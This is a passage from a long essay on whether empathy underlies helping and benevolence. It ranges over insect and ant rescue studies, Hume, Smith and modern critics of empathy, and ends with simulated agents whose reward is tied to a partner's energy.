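Honeybees certainly warn one another of danger. A forager that meets a hornet near a flower patch returns to the hive and gives a "stop signal", which makes other bees stop advertising that patch (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*). The signal concerns only that patch, whereas an emotional state should have wider effects. Baciadonna and colleagues list this generality among seven features that separate emotions from reflexes. Emotions also outlast their cause and vary in strength with it.

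A drop of sugar does seem to have wider effects. In earlier work by Solvi and colleagues, it also helped bumblebees recover faster from a simulated predator attack, which information about food would not easily explain. Researchers could run the same test on a bee that has only met a rewarded companion. If that bee also recovers faster, it has probably picked up its companion's state and not just learned about food.

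Some researchers doubt that the flower test measures emotion even in a single bee. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* proposes instead that an experience changes how strongly an animal responds across the range of colours, which would make "optimistic" only a label for the behaviour. Others have suggested that sugar makes bees more motivated to feed. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, reply that motivation is itself a mental state, so this replaces one mental-state explanation with another. They add that a recent study compared motivation, attention and emotion-like bias directly and found that bias explained the bees' responses best.

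None of this shows that a bee feels anything. Mendl treats an emotion as having four components: behaviour, changes in the body and brain, effects on judgement, and conscious experience. Researchers can measure the first three in animals but have to infer the last, and people sometimes have emotional reactions without being conscious of them. Many animals stop trying to escape shocks after a series they could not avoid. This looks like despair, but Chittka and colleagues warn that cockroaches do the same after researchers have cut off their heads.

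The third claim does not depend on consciousness. The bumblebee experiments are good evidence that emotional contagion can happen in an insect, but they are a single set of experiments on a good mood and did not test whether bees catch distress.

### Digging out a nestmate

In 1874, the naturalist Thomas Belt described ants rescuing a nestmate. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?* (2024) recounts how Belt put a small stone on an army ant in Nicaragua, and its nestmates bit at the stone and tugged at the ant's legs until it was free.

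Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues (2009) studied this experimentally in *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives*. They looped a nylon thread around an ant's waist, tied it to a disc of filter paper and hid the paper under sand, so that only the front of the ant showed. They then watched how five ants from one colony behaved over seven minutes. They ran nine tests with each of six things in the sand: a nestmate, an ant of the same species from another colony, an ant of another species, a cricket larva, a nestmate chilled until it stopped moving, and an empty snare.

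The ants tried to free the active nestmate in all nine tests. They dug, carried sand away and pulled at its legs, but never at its delicate antennae, and they bit the thread once they had exposed it. They never tried to free anything else. They attacked strangers and crickets, and ignored the empty snare and the chilled nestmate. Mice, by contrast, tend a companion that has stopped moving.

Each colony of this species has one queen, so nestmates are close relatives and Hamilton's rule can explain why selection favoured rescue. The mechanism is less clear. Nowbahari and colleagues think the trapped ant releases a chemical that differs between colonies. This signal could make nestmates dig and pull, but the researchers doubt it could guide them to the thread itself.

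*Do They Know What They Are Doing?* tested this precision in red wood ants by putting two wire loops on the trapped ant, one that held it by the waist and one that sat on its leg without restraining it. The rescuers did not favour the loop that held the ant. They may therefore bite at any foreign object on a nestmate in trouble, which would also explain the bites at the nylon. An ant that does this can appear to understand what is holding its nestmate without understanding it.

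### What sets off a rescue

Ants of different species respond to different signals. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* collects the evidence:

| Ant | Emergency | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf-cutting ant (*Atta cephalotes*) | Burial | Sound the trapped ant makes by rubbing parts of its body together |
| Tropical fire ant (*Solenopsis geminata*) | Burial | Mainly carbon dioxide from the trapped ant |
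| Matabele ant (*Megaponera analis*) | Injury in a raid | Two sulphur compounds from glands at the jaws |
| Desert harvester ant (*Veromessor pergandei*) | Spider's web | Probably a substance from the head |

Matabele ants hunt termites, whose soldiers often bite off the ants' legs. In 2017, Erik Frank and colleagues reported that nestmates carry 9 to 15 injured ants home each day. When the researchers made injured ants walk back alone, 32% died on the way, compared with 10% of healthy ants. Most of the injured ants that died were caught by spiders. Frank and colleagues also smeared healthy ants with the contents of ants' jaw glands and put them in the path of a returning raiding party. Their nestmates picked them up and carried them home as if they were injured.

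The chemical can therefore set off a rescue when nothing is wrong. The rescuer may still feel something, since an actor's false tears can also arouse real concern. But people usually stop comforting someone who turns out to be acting. Researchers could test whether ants also stop by repeatedly smearing the same healthy ant and letting the same nestmates carry it. If the nestmates never learned to leave it alone, the chemical would matter more to them than the ant's condition.

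Matabele ants rescue some injured ants but leave behind those that have lost five legs. An ant has to fold itself into the right position before another can carry it, and the badly injured ones do not do this. Which ants are saved may therefore depend on how the victim behaves and not on any judgement by the rescuer.

### Wounds, infections and food

Back in the nest, Matabele ants lick their nestmates' wounds. When Frank and colleagues prevented this, 80% of the injured ants died, compared with 10% of those that received care. In 2023, Frank's group reported that the ants also treat infected wounds with an antimicrobial secretion from a gland on the thorax, which cut deaths among infected ants by about 90%. An infection changes the waxy chemicals on an ant's surface, which is probably how nestmates detect it.

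Florida carpenter ants go further and amputate. Frank and colleagues reported in 2024 that when an ant has an infected wound on its thigh, a nestmate licks the wound and then bites through the top of the leg. Amputation raised survival from under 40% to over 90%. When the wound is lower on the leg, nestmates only clean it, which raised survival from about 15% to about 75%. An amputation takes at least 40 minutes, and bacteria from the lower leg seem to spread into the body too quickly for it to help.

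Carpenter ants match their help to the injured ant's needs. De Waal's Russian doll model would trace such help back to emotional contagion, but ants could also provide it by following a simple rule, biting off the leg if the wound is high and licking the wound if it is low. Natural selection can match the treatment to the injury without any ant understanding why it works.

Ants also groom each other to remove the spores of deadly fungi. Matthias Konrad and colleagues found in 2012 that groomers pick up slight infections that strengthen their own defences, so they may benefit directly. Christopher Pull and colleagues showed in 2018 that once a fungus has taken hold in a pupa, workers of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus* pull the pupa out of its cocoon, bite holes in it and spray it with formic acid, which kills both the pupa and the fungus. The trigger is again a change in surface chemicals.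 Killing the pupa protects the colony, but it is hard to see as something the workers do for the pupa's sake.

Touch alone can make an ant share food. A hungry ant taps a nestmate's head with its antennae and forelegs until the nestmate brings up a drop of liquid food stored in its crop. Bert Hölldobler found that certain beetles living in ant nests get fed by imitating these taps. A person can also get a drop from a well-fed ant by touching its lower lip with a hair.

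### If ants pass the tests used for rats

Two of the biologists who studied snared ants, Karen Hollis and Elise Nowbahari, helped to write a critique of the trapped-rat experiment of 2011. Vasconcelos, Hollis and colleagues (2012), in *Pro-sociality without empathy*, compared the two lines of research. Oxford University's *Rat and ant rescues 'don't show empathy'* summarises the likeness: both animals pull at the captive's legs or tail, then bite at whatever is holding it. Researchers attributed the rats' behaviour to empathy and explained the ants' behaviour without it. The argument runs:

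1. Ants and rats do much the same thing when a companion is trapped.
2. Ants can do this without empathy.
3. So the behaviour does not by itself show that rats have empathy.

The conclusion is modest. It allows that rats may have empathy and says only that their rescues are not enough to show it.

Balcombe, in *Essays & Articles*, objects to the writer Matt Ridley's bolder conclusion from the critique that rats have no empathy because ants have none. Balcombe asks why rats should be judged by ants, when rats laugh, show pessimism and know something about their own knowledge. He is right that the same behaviour can have different causes. A sprinkler and a firefighter both put out fires, but that is no reason to think the firefighter is a machine. But pessimism is a poor way to separate rats from insects, because *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias*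 reports it in bees too, from the same kind of test that researchers use on rats.

The second step of the critique is an assumption that biologists found easy to accept in 2012. The bumblebee experiment weakens it somewhat by showing that an insect's state can change when it sees another's. The chemical triggers still support the assumption for ants, because they are enough to cause rescue without shared distress.

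The first step is also only partly true. Rats have to learn how to open the tube, so their rescues cannot be a ready-made response like digging. Ants have passed the simplest of the tests used for rats, but *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* notes that nobody had made them choose between a nestmate and food, given them drugs to see whether they stop helping, or tested whether an ant that has been trapped becomes a better rescuer.

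Vasconcelos and colleagues think evidence of empathy must show that the helper represents the other's emotional state and that its goal is to improve the other's wellbeing. They recommend two standard tests for a goal. In *goal devaluation*, researchers make the result of an action worthless and see whether the animal stops. In a test of *causal sensitivity*, they change which action produces the result and see whether the animal changes its behaviour. In an example from Oxford University, a trapped animal becomes calmer when the potential helper moves away, so a helper that wants to relieve its distress should leave.

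Rescues from antlions might allow such a test. An antlion is an insect larva that waits at the bottom of a sand pit and seizes ants that fall in. In 48 laboratory tests with the ant *Formica cinerea*, a nestmate tried to help in 28 but never got the victim out alive, and in 3 the antlion also caught the rescuer. If the same ants had repeated chances to attempt a rescue, those that cared about the result should eventually give up or try something else.

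### The missing link between sharing and helping

Finding both contagion and helping in the same animal is not enough to establish the fourth claim. *Emotional contagion and prosocial behaviour in fish* (Kareklas and Oliveira, 2024) sets out what researchers would have to show. One animal must be in an emotional state, and another must recognise and share it. The second must then help the first in a way that addresses that state.

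No published study appears to show an invertebrate sharing another's emotional state and helping as a result. The bumblebee experiment was about a shared state and involved no helping, because a bee that has just drunk sugar water doesn't need help. The ant experiments show plenty of helping, but researchers have not measured whether the helper's emotional state changes.

*Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* (Jaimes-Nino, Bar and colleagues, 2026) compared *Cataglyphis nigra* workers that tried to free a tied-up nestmate with workers that came close but did nothing. The rescuers were no faster or larger overall, but they reached the trapped ant about four minutes sooner and slowed down near it. Nine genes were more active in the rescuers in every tissue tested, which included the antennae and three parts of the brain. Several of these are immune genes. Gene activity differed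 most in the mushroom bodies, the brain regions that combine information from the senses.

Jaimes-Nino and colleagues suggest that the genes affect how responsive an ant is to others or how well it detects alarm signals. Neither requires the ant to share the trapped ant's state. The researchers also froze each rescuer after 20 seconds of biting or pulling but left the other ants until the 15-minute test was over, so some of the differences between the two groups may reflect what the ants did in that time.

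Researchers already have most of what they need to test directly whether insects share one another's states. In 2017, Patrizia d'Ettorre and colleagues gave carpenter ants a judgement-bias test. Researchers could give the same test to ants of a species that rescues nestmates, after each ant had spent a few minutes near a snared nestmate it could not reach. If these ants were more pessimistic than ants that had been near a free nestmate, the snared nestmate's trouble would have affected their state.

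The researchers could then look for a drug that prevents this pessimism but still lets the ant detect the alarm chemical, dig and look after the brood. If drugged ants stopped freeing their nestmates, the change of state would probably be part of what makes them help. If they dug as hard as ever, the chemical would be enough to make them help without the change of state.

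## Is empathy enough for benevolence, or even needed for it?

Even if a nestmate's distress turned out to be part of what makes an ant dig, the ant might not want its nestmate to be better off. The fifth claim is that the motive to help amounts to benevolence and can reach beyond partners. David Hume and Adam Smith disagreed about much of this in the eighteenth century, when they wrote about "sympathy", which covers much of what people now call empathy.

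### How Hume thought feelings spread

Hume, in *Of the love of fame*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), explains how one person comes to feel what another feels. Hume thought that an idea, such as the thought of grief, differs from an impression, such as grief itself, only in being less vivid. Sympathy then works as follows:

1. An observer notices the outward signs of another's feeling and forms an idea of it.
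2. The observer is always vividly aware of themselves, and some of this vividness passes to anything they connect with themselves.
3. They are connected to the other person because both are human, and more closely if the other is nearby, familiar, similar or related.
4. The idea of the feeling therefore becomes more vivid, until it turns into the feeling itself.

Hume's *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* compares people to strings wound to the same tension, so that when one moves, the others move too. But people infer another's feeling from its effects, such as a cry, or from its causes, rather than perceiving it directly. Hume expected that seeing the instruments laid out and the irons heating before an operation would be enough to make him feel pity and terror.

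The perception-action model makes predictions like Hume's about familiarity and similarity. But in Hume's account, the observer first thinks of the feeling as someone else's, which simple contagion does not require.

### When sympathy becomes benevolence

Hume defines benevolence as a desire for the happiness of someone we love and an aversion to their misery. He sees that sympathy with pain does not obviously lead to benevolence. Sharing someone's misery is unpleasant, so we might come to dislike the person who causes us to feel it.

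Hume answers that the result depends on how strong the sympathy is. If it is weak, we feel only a little of the other person's present discomfort, and we tend to look down on them. If it is stronger, we also imagine the rest of their life and hope for their future happiness. If it is too strong, their pain takes up all our attention. Hume observed that people often feel tenderly towards a criminal on the way to the scaffold, but that anyone who watches a man tortured on the rack is too horrified for tenderness.

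This horror resembles personal distress, which made most of Batson's unconcerned students leave when they could. So sharing another's pain is not enough for benevolence, and sharing more of it can make benevolence less likely. Hume's middle case includes an interest in how the other's life will go, which contagion lacks. In his example, horses are about to trample a stranger asleep in a field. The sleeper feels no fear that Hume could catch, but Hume would still run to help.

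Hume also thought that benevolence arises when one person's happiness depends on another's. He gives the example of two merchants who become partners and come to love each other because they gain and lose together, whereas two tradesmen competing in a town with work for only one come to hate each other. In the terms used earlier, the merchants have a positive stake in each other and the tradesmen a negative one. Biologists' formulas for stakes don't specify a motive, but Hume claims that a shared fortune produces real affection. He offers this as common experience, though, and some business partners care only about the money.

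### Correcting for distance

If sympathy depends on closeness, it will be biased. Hume accepted that we sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners, but he said we still approve of the same moral qualities in China as in England.

He explained this by saying that we judge people from "steady and general points of view". We consider how a person affects those around them, whoever those people are. A man may feel more affection for his hard-working servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books, without thinking that the servant is more admirable. He knows that he would feel more affection for Brutus if they had met. Similarly, a beautiful face gives less pleasure from twenty paces away, but nobody thinks it has become less beautiful.

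Taking up the general point of view corrects what people think and say more than what they feel. Hume admitted that people seldom love what is far away and brings them no benefit. Someone may therefore judge strangers fairly and still not care much what happens to them.

### Smith's impartial spectator

Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), argued that we sympathise by imagining ourselves in the other person's situation, and that we respond more to the situation than to the feeling we see. If we meet a man in a rage and don't know what provoked him, we don't share his anger and are more likely to side with the person he is threatening. We can also feel what the other person does not, as when we pity a man who has lost his reason but laughs and sings.

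This explains better than Hume's account how Anne can feel sorry for Peter without sharing his anger. But imagining ourselves in someone's place can mislead us, because they may not want what we would want there.

Smith thought sympathy was too weak to overcome self-interest. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he imagines an earthquake destroying China. A humane European would express his sorrow, reflect on how uncertain life is, and then sleep soundly, though he would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified by the idea of sacrificing a hundred million people to save his finger.

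Smith attributes this horror to conscience, which he describes as an impartial spectator. He argues that the "feeble spark of benevolence" in human nature cannot explain it. To compare our interests with someone else's, we have to look at both as a third person with no connection to either of us would. We then see that we are only one person among many. We start learning to do this in childhood, when we leave indulgent parents for playmates who will not put up with our tempers.

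Hume's general point of view mainly corrects our judgements of character, while Smith's spectator also restrains what we do. But Smith says we usually accept this restraint out of love for what is honourable and noble in our own character, which is stronger than love of our neighbour. Someone who gave up a finger to save other people only for this reason would have done the right thing, but not out of benevolence.

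Smith also thought it useless to worry about distant people whom we can neither help nor harm. His argument applies to fewer people now that a European can send money to distant earthquake survivors in minutes.

### Favouring one sick child

Batson, writing for the National Humanities Center, concludes that people are capable of altruism and that empathic concern produces it. He also found that this concern can make people unfair. In an experiment he published with three colleagues in 1995, students heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill ten-year-old girl on a charity's waiting list for a treatment that would make her life more comfortable. The students could move her into a group that would get help immediately, but this would delay help for children who were in greater need or had waited longer.

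The researchers had asked some students to stay objective while they listened and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Of those who stayed objective, 33% moved her up, compared with 73% of those who imagined her feelings.

In another experiment from the same paper, students assigned two people to tasks, one of which was more pleasant. Those who felt concern for one of the two people were more likely to favour that person. They still agreed with the other students that favouritism was less fair and less moral, so concern had not changed their view of what was right.

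The students who moved Sheri up may have been entirely benevolent towards her. They wanted her to suffer less, probably at least partly for her own sake. The experiment therefore shows that benevolence towards one person can harm others whom the helper has not thought about, not that concern falls short of benevolence. Someone who cares about all the children needs a way to compare their needs, which feeling for one of them does not provide.

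### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that results like these are a reason to rely less on empathy. Bloom (2014), in *Against Empathy*, an essay that he later developed into a book, defines empathy as experiencing the world as another person does, including feeling their pain. Bloom (2017), in *Empathy and Its Discontents*, accepts that it can lead people to help, but raises several objections:

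- It focuses on a few people, so it is insensitive to numbers. Nobody can feel a thousand times as much for a thousand sick children as for one.
- It is biased.
- It can motivate cruelty and aggression.
- It can exhaust people who feel it often.

Bloom's objection about cruelty concerns people who feel for a victim and want revenge. It does not depend on a torturer who understands what will hurt. In an interview with Guernica, *the trouble with empathy*, he reports that more empathetic people wanted harsher retaliation. Hume similarly observed that the more we pity a victim, the more we hate whoever caused the suffering.

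Bloom recommends compassion instead of empathy. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* quotes him describing compassion as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others". In the Garrison Institute's *Less Empathy, More Kindness*, he cites the neuroscientists Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki, who describe compassion as warmth and concern without shared suffering.

Klimecki, Singer and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who had trained to share others' suffering felt worse when they watched videos of people in distress. After further training in compassion, they felt better again. Everyone in this group trained in empathy first, so the experiment does not show what compassion training would do for people who had not recently practised sharing pain. But it suggests that people can learn to respond to suffering with concern and less distress.

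Critics object to how Bloom uses the word "empathy". Current Affairs' *Empathy* (2017) argues that his definition has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by the word, since many include compassion in it. Stephen Pope, a theologian, doubts that anyone thinks feeling what others feel is strictly necessary for being good, let alone sufficient. On this reading, Bloom's argument doesn't count against benevolence, because he objects to sharing feelings and recommends concern, which is much closer to benevolence.

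But if Bloom objects only to shared feeling, the experiment with Sheri does not clearly support him. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, also a critic of empathy, points out in *Is empathy necessary for morality* (2011) that what Batson calls empathy would be better called "concern". The students who imagined Sheri's feelings may also have shared her distress, but if concern led them to favour her, replacing shared feeling with compassion would not have stopped them.

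In his book, Bloom argues for *rational* compassion, and reasoning may be the main thing that makes compassion fair. Feeling may still be useful too. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* that people don't have to choose between the two. A doctor might use a fair rule to decide which child to treat first, then use empathy to work out how to comfort that child.

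### Prinz's argument that morality can do without empathy

Prinz agrees with Hume that moral judgements are based on emotion, but denies that the emotion has to be empathy. Passos-Ferreira (2015), in *In defense of empathy*, sets out the general form of his argument:

1. Moral judgements consist of feelings of approval and disapproval.
2. Empathy may contribute to these feelings, but they can occur without it.
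3. If they can occur without it, empathy is not necessary for morality.
4. So empathy is not necessary for morality.

Most of the disagreement is over the second premise. *Not By Empathy Alone*, a collection of extracts from Prinz's paper, supports it with several examples. Most people think it would be wrong to kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five others, although there are five people to empathise with on one side and one on the other. People can condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone it harms. A robbery victim can judge that the thief wronged them without empathising with themselves.

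Prinz thinks emotions other than empathy can also motivate people to act morally. A man with a violent temper may stop himself from hitting his wife because he expects to feel guilty. Angry people will pay to punish cheats, but Prinz cites evidence that empathy leads people to help mainly when helping is easy. He also cites a study in which children who watched someone in need with concern were more likely to help, but children who shared that person's emotion were not.

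Some of his evidence is weak. He cites a 1972 experiment in which 87.5% of people who found a dime in a phone booth helped a passer-by pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who found nothing, and concludes that happiness has a far larger effect than empathy. But the experiment had only 41 participants, and when James Weyant and Russell Clark repeated it in 1977, finding a dime made no clear difference.

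Prinz may be right that morality does not require empathy, but his examples are weaker evidence about benevolence. Judging that tax evasion is wrong does not involve wanting anyone in particular to be better off. The man who controls his temper to avoid guilt is as self-interested as Stich's parent. An angry person may want the cheat to suffer without caring much about the victim.

Prinz also thinks concern does "somewhat better" than empathy as a basis for moral judgement, though he considers it of limited use. Concern is clearly more important than empathy for benevolence. The sick man who gave away his theatre ticket had to want someone else to enjoy the play, but he didn't have to share anyone's feelings.

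Whether benevolence requires empathy depends on how broadly we define empathy. Benevolence requires some understanding of another's situation, because otherwise the wish for their good could not guide any action, but it does not require feeling what they feel. The understanding can be very basic. Someone who buys mosquito nets for strangers needs to know that malaria kills people, but doesn't need to imagine having a fever.

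### Learning to care

An adult who can care about others without sharing their feelings may still have needed to share feelings as a child to learn to care, just as an adult who reads silently may once have needed to read aloud.

Borg (2014), in *From ape empathy to human morality?*, thinks Prinz dismisses this possibility too quickly. Prinz points out that children can tell moral rules from conventions, such as rules about clothing, before age three. He says that empathy does not enter actively into their moral reasoning until high school, citing a 1979 study by Nancy Eisenberg-Berg.

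That study asked 125 schoolchildren about four stories. In one, a poor village with just enough food for itself must decide whether to feed another village that lost its crops in a flood. Borg objects that a young child might feel for a crying playmate but find it hard to feel for a village of people they can't see. But second-graders often gave reasons such as "he's hungry", which Eisenberg-Berg treated as a simple form of empathy. Other research has found that children comfort others by the age of one.

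People with psychopathy lack empathy and have a poor understanding of morality, perhaps because they never learned to care about others' pain. Prinz suggests instead that both problems result from weak emotions in general. A child who feels little fear, for example, learns less from punishment.

Passos-Ferreira replies that the two explanations are compatible. A child who feels little fear cannot easily share another's fear, which may be why the child doesn't learn to care. She adds that children can copy a frightened face but can't learn guilt just by copying, because they can't see what a guilty person feels guilty about.

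Evidence from autism may suggest that benevolence doesn't require empathy. Passos-Ferreira notes that the philosopher Jeannette Kennett took autistic people as proof that moral agency can develop without empathy. But some autistic people who struggle to tell what others are feeling are very concerned once they know. They would be a counterexample to the claim that benevolence depends on recognizing others' feelings easily, but not to the claim that it develops from being affected by those feelings.

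Borg also applies the argument to whole species. Human morality may have evolved from the empathy of our ape ancestors, even if people no longer need empathy for every moral judgement. She acknowledges that this would not show that empathy was necessary, because another emotion might have led to the same result. But the claim that benevolence evolved from empathy can be true even if benevolence could have evolved another way.

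### Can animals be benevolent without concepts of mind or morality?

In *Of the love and hatred of animals*, Hume thought that fear, anger and grief spread among animals much as they do among people. He noticed that animals play with the same claws and teeth they fight with, but are careful not to hurt each other, and took this as proof that they sense each other's pain. This restraint might also be a habit, since an animal that bites too hard may lose its playmate. Hume suspected that envy and malice were more common in animals than pity, because pity takes more imagination.

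In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Rowlands distinguishes moral agents, who are responsible for what they do, from moral subjects, who only need to act for moral reasons. Suppose a child's crying upsets a dog, and the dog goes to comfort the child. The child's distress is a good reason to help, and Rowlands thinks the dog can act on that reason without being able to think about it.

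Followers of Kant object that an animal that cannot examine its motives has no control over them, so its feelings determine what it does. Rowlands replies that the ability to examine motives does not explain control, because a person's thoughts about their motives may determine what they do just as an animal's feelings do.

This dispute is about moral responsibility, which benevolence does not depend on. A mother can want her child to be well without ever thinking that she ought to, and she might be no less benevolent for that.

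It is harder to see how an animal could be benevolent without knowing that others have minds. The philosopher Susana Monsó addressed a similar problem in *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers* (2015), which describes an animal that recognises signs of distress, such as cries, without knowing that the other animal feels anything. The signs reliably upset it, and this makes it want to comfort the other. Monsó argues that this is a minimal form of moral empathy, because the animal is distressed *about* the other's behaviour and not just distressed.

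An animal that helps a crying companion might only want the crying to stop. If a drug silenced the companion without healing its injury, such an animal would lose interest, while a benevolent one would keep helping. If an animal also responded to a limp, a wound or a cold body, and helped in a different way each time, it would be harder to dismiss its help as an attempt to stop the noise.

Benevolence does not always require a concept of mind, because part of another's good is physical. An animal that wants its infant to be warm, and not only as a means to something else, wants something good for the infant. If the animal had no concept of mind, its benevolence would be limited, since it could not want to relieve a sorrow that the infant did not show.

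### From partners to strangers

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher gives an account of how people came to help others besides their partners. He thinks our ancestors, like chimpanzees and bonobos today, cared about each other enough to live in groups but not enough to live together smoothly. They often failed to help each other, and then had to spend a lot of time making peace. Kitcher calls these lapses *altruism failures*.

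He describes an altruist as someone whose wishes take account of what another wants, to a degree that varies with the person and the situation. In a simple version, a hunter gives weight w to a companion's benefit and 1 − w to their own. Suppose some meat is worth 2 to the hunter and 5 to a hungry companion. The hunter shares if

5w > 2(1 − w)

which requires w to be above 2/7, or about 0.29. If w is 0.4 for a friend, sharing is worth 2 and keeping the meat is worth 1.2, so the hunter shares. If w is 0.1 for a less familiar member of the group, sharing is worth 0.5 and keeping the meat is worth 1.8, so that person goes hungry.

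Kitcher thinks people began to repair such failures once they could make and follow rules, which members of a small group would have discussed together. If the group punishes anyone who refuses to share, and the hunter expects to lose 2 from the punishment, keeping the meat is no longer worth anything, so the hunter shares with both people. Later, groups that traded or needed peace had reason to extend some of their rules to outsiders.

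The rule changes what the hunter does, but w is still 0.1. A hunter who shares only to avoid punishment does not want the other person's good, so Kitcher's account more easily explains the spread of helping than the spread of benevolence.

Rules could still lead to benevolence indirectly. Hume remarked that anyone who does good to others, from any motive, comes to feel some kindness towards them. Stich's runner, who still wanted to run after giving up on the Olympics, shows how a desire can outlast the reason for it. Vampire bats that researchers had caged together at random also continued to groom each other more afterwards. A rule that makes strangers share food or work together might lead them to form similar bonds.

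This would produce care for the strangers people meet, but caring about people they will never meet needs something more, such as the thought that those people suffer in the same way. Rules can also work against benevolence, since a group may forbid its members to help an enemy. Nobody can observe how the earliest rules arose, so Kitcher's account is plausible but has little direct evidence.

### Does an evolutionary origin discredit benevolence?

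If people care about others because caring helped their ancestors to reproduce, they may wonder whether others' welfare really matters. The philosopher Sharon Street uses a version of this worry in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) to argue against realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them.

Street begins with the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Realists then have to explain how this influence relates to the truth about value, and she thinks both possible answers are bad for them:

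- If there is no relation, selection pushed people's values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they had ended up anywhere near it.
- If selection favoured ancestors who recognised the truth, realists are making a scientific claim, and there is a simpler explanation. Parents who valued their children looked after them and had more descendants, whether or not children matter independently of what anyone thinks.

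Street concludes that realism is false, but in her view a benevolent person still has reason to help, because what is valuable depends on what valuing creatures already care about. Benevolence is also a desire rather than a belief, so its origin cannot show that it is false. A wish for another's good can be sincere whatever its evolutionary function, as de Waal's point about motives implies. Street's argument counts only against the further belief that benevolence would be good even if nobody valued it.

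Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended this belief in 2012, at least for benevolence towards everyone. They argue that selection can explain why people favour their relatives and partners, but not why anyone would think a stranger's good matters as much as their own. Ancestors who acted on that idea would have given resources to competitors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people arrived at the idea by reasoning, so Street's argument does not discredit it.

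Selection may have contributed to universal benevolence without favouring it directly. People may have begun with an evolved belief that their own child's suffering is bad, and then reasoned that other children's suffering must be bad too. If Street's argument undermines that first belief, reasoning consistently from it does not make the conclusion more secure. The reply works only if reason alone can show that suffering is bad, even to someone who cares about nobody. Even then, it protects only impartial benevolence. Selection easily explains a parent's belief that their own child matters more than a stranger's, so that belief would still be open to Street's objection.

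## Can an artificial agent be made to help by tying its own state to another's?

Simulated agents are programs that choose actions in a simple artificial world. Programmers can build agents that differ only in whether a partner's need affects the agent's own state, and then compare how much the agents help. Biologists cannot easily change how much one animal's need affects another without changing something else about the animals.

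In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) got an artificial agent that learns by trial and error to help another by tying its own state to the other's. They modelled their simplest task on de Waal's experiments with capuchin monkeys, in which a monkey with food shared it through a mesh with a neighbour that had none.

### Agents that keep their energy up

Each agent has an energy level and a *set point*, the level it should stay near. Its *drive*, D, grows as its energy moves away from the set point. The agent gets a reward when its drive falls and a penalty when it rises, so it learns to keep its own energy near the set point.

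In the food-sharing task, one agent has a supply of food that its partner cannot reach. The partner cannot take any actions. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, the agent with the food can eat, which makes its own energy high, or pass food, which makes its partner's energy high. Without food, high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and low energy stays low. A run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

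An agent that earns rewards only for its own energy should always eat, because passing food puts its own energy at risk. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent:

| Version | Sees the partner's energy? | Partner's drive adds to its own? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, needed or not |
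| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low |

In the affective and full versions, the agent's drive is

D = D(self) + w D(partner)

where w is the strength of the coupling, which Yoshida and Man set at 0.5. The agent's energy does not fall when its partner's does. Only its drive rises, so a well-fed agent with a hungry partner still has something to gain by acting.

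### One step of the task

Yoshida and Man calculate the drive from how desirable each energy level is, which they set at 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. The drive is the negative natural logarithm of this desirability, so it rises from 0.05 at high energy to 3.00 at low energy.

Suppose the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low. If it eats, its own energy stays high and its partner's stays low, so its total drive is 0.05 + 3.00w. If it passes the food, its partner's energy becomes high, but its own has a 0.1 chance of becoming low. This risk costs it 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.294 on average. Passing is better if

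2.94w > 0.294

which means that w has to be above 0.1. At w = 0.5, the expected drive is 1.55 after eating and 0.37 after passing, so the agent should pass.

This calculation covers only one step. The agents in the experiment learned to maximise reward over many steps, and an agent that goes hungry after passing food can eat at the next step. The simplification still helps to explain what they learned. If both agents are hungry, eating saves the agent 2.94 and passing saves it only 2.94w, so at w = 0.5 it should feed itself first. An agent that cannot see its partner should pass food whenever the chance that the partner is hungry exceeds about 11%. It will therefore often feed a partner that is not hungry, as the affective version did.

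The condition for passing has the same form as Hamilton's rule, rB > C, and the rule for stakes, sb > c, but r and s concern numbers of offspring, while w concerns what the agent learns to do. Still, if natural selection shaped a weight like w in animals, it should have favoured a larger weight towards partners in which the animal had a larger stake.

### When the partner can return the favour

In another of Yoshida and Man's tasks, both agents move around a field, collecting food and eating or sharing it. Each agent has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that leaves it unable to move. It then starves unless its partner brings it food.

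Each agent therefore has a stake in the other's welfare, since it may later need the other to rescue it. Yet agents without coupling did not learn to help, probably because the benefit was too distant. An agent has an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and Yoshida and Man's learning method gives a reward 500 steps away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. Coupled agents did learn to carry food to an immobile partner, because the partner's need immediately affected their own drive.

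This suggests how feeling for a partner could be useful to an animal that cannot foresee the benefit of helping. If the animal immediately finds its partner's need unpleasant, it does not have to learn that helping will benefit it later.

### Learning to read a partner's display

In these experiments, the program gave the agents direct access to their partner's energy. Animals have no such access and have to rely on signs such as cries and facial expressions. Yoshida and Man therefore ran further experiments in which the agent had to learn to read its partner:

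1. A fixed formula turns each agent's energy into a display of five numbers, which stand for something like a facial expression. Both agents have the same formula.
2. The agent observes its own display and its own energy, and trains a small network, the *decoder*, to work out the energy from the display.
3. It applies the decoder to its partner's display to estimate the partner's energy.
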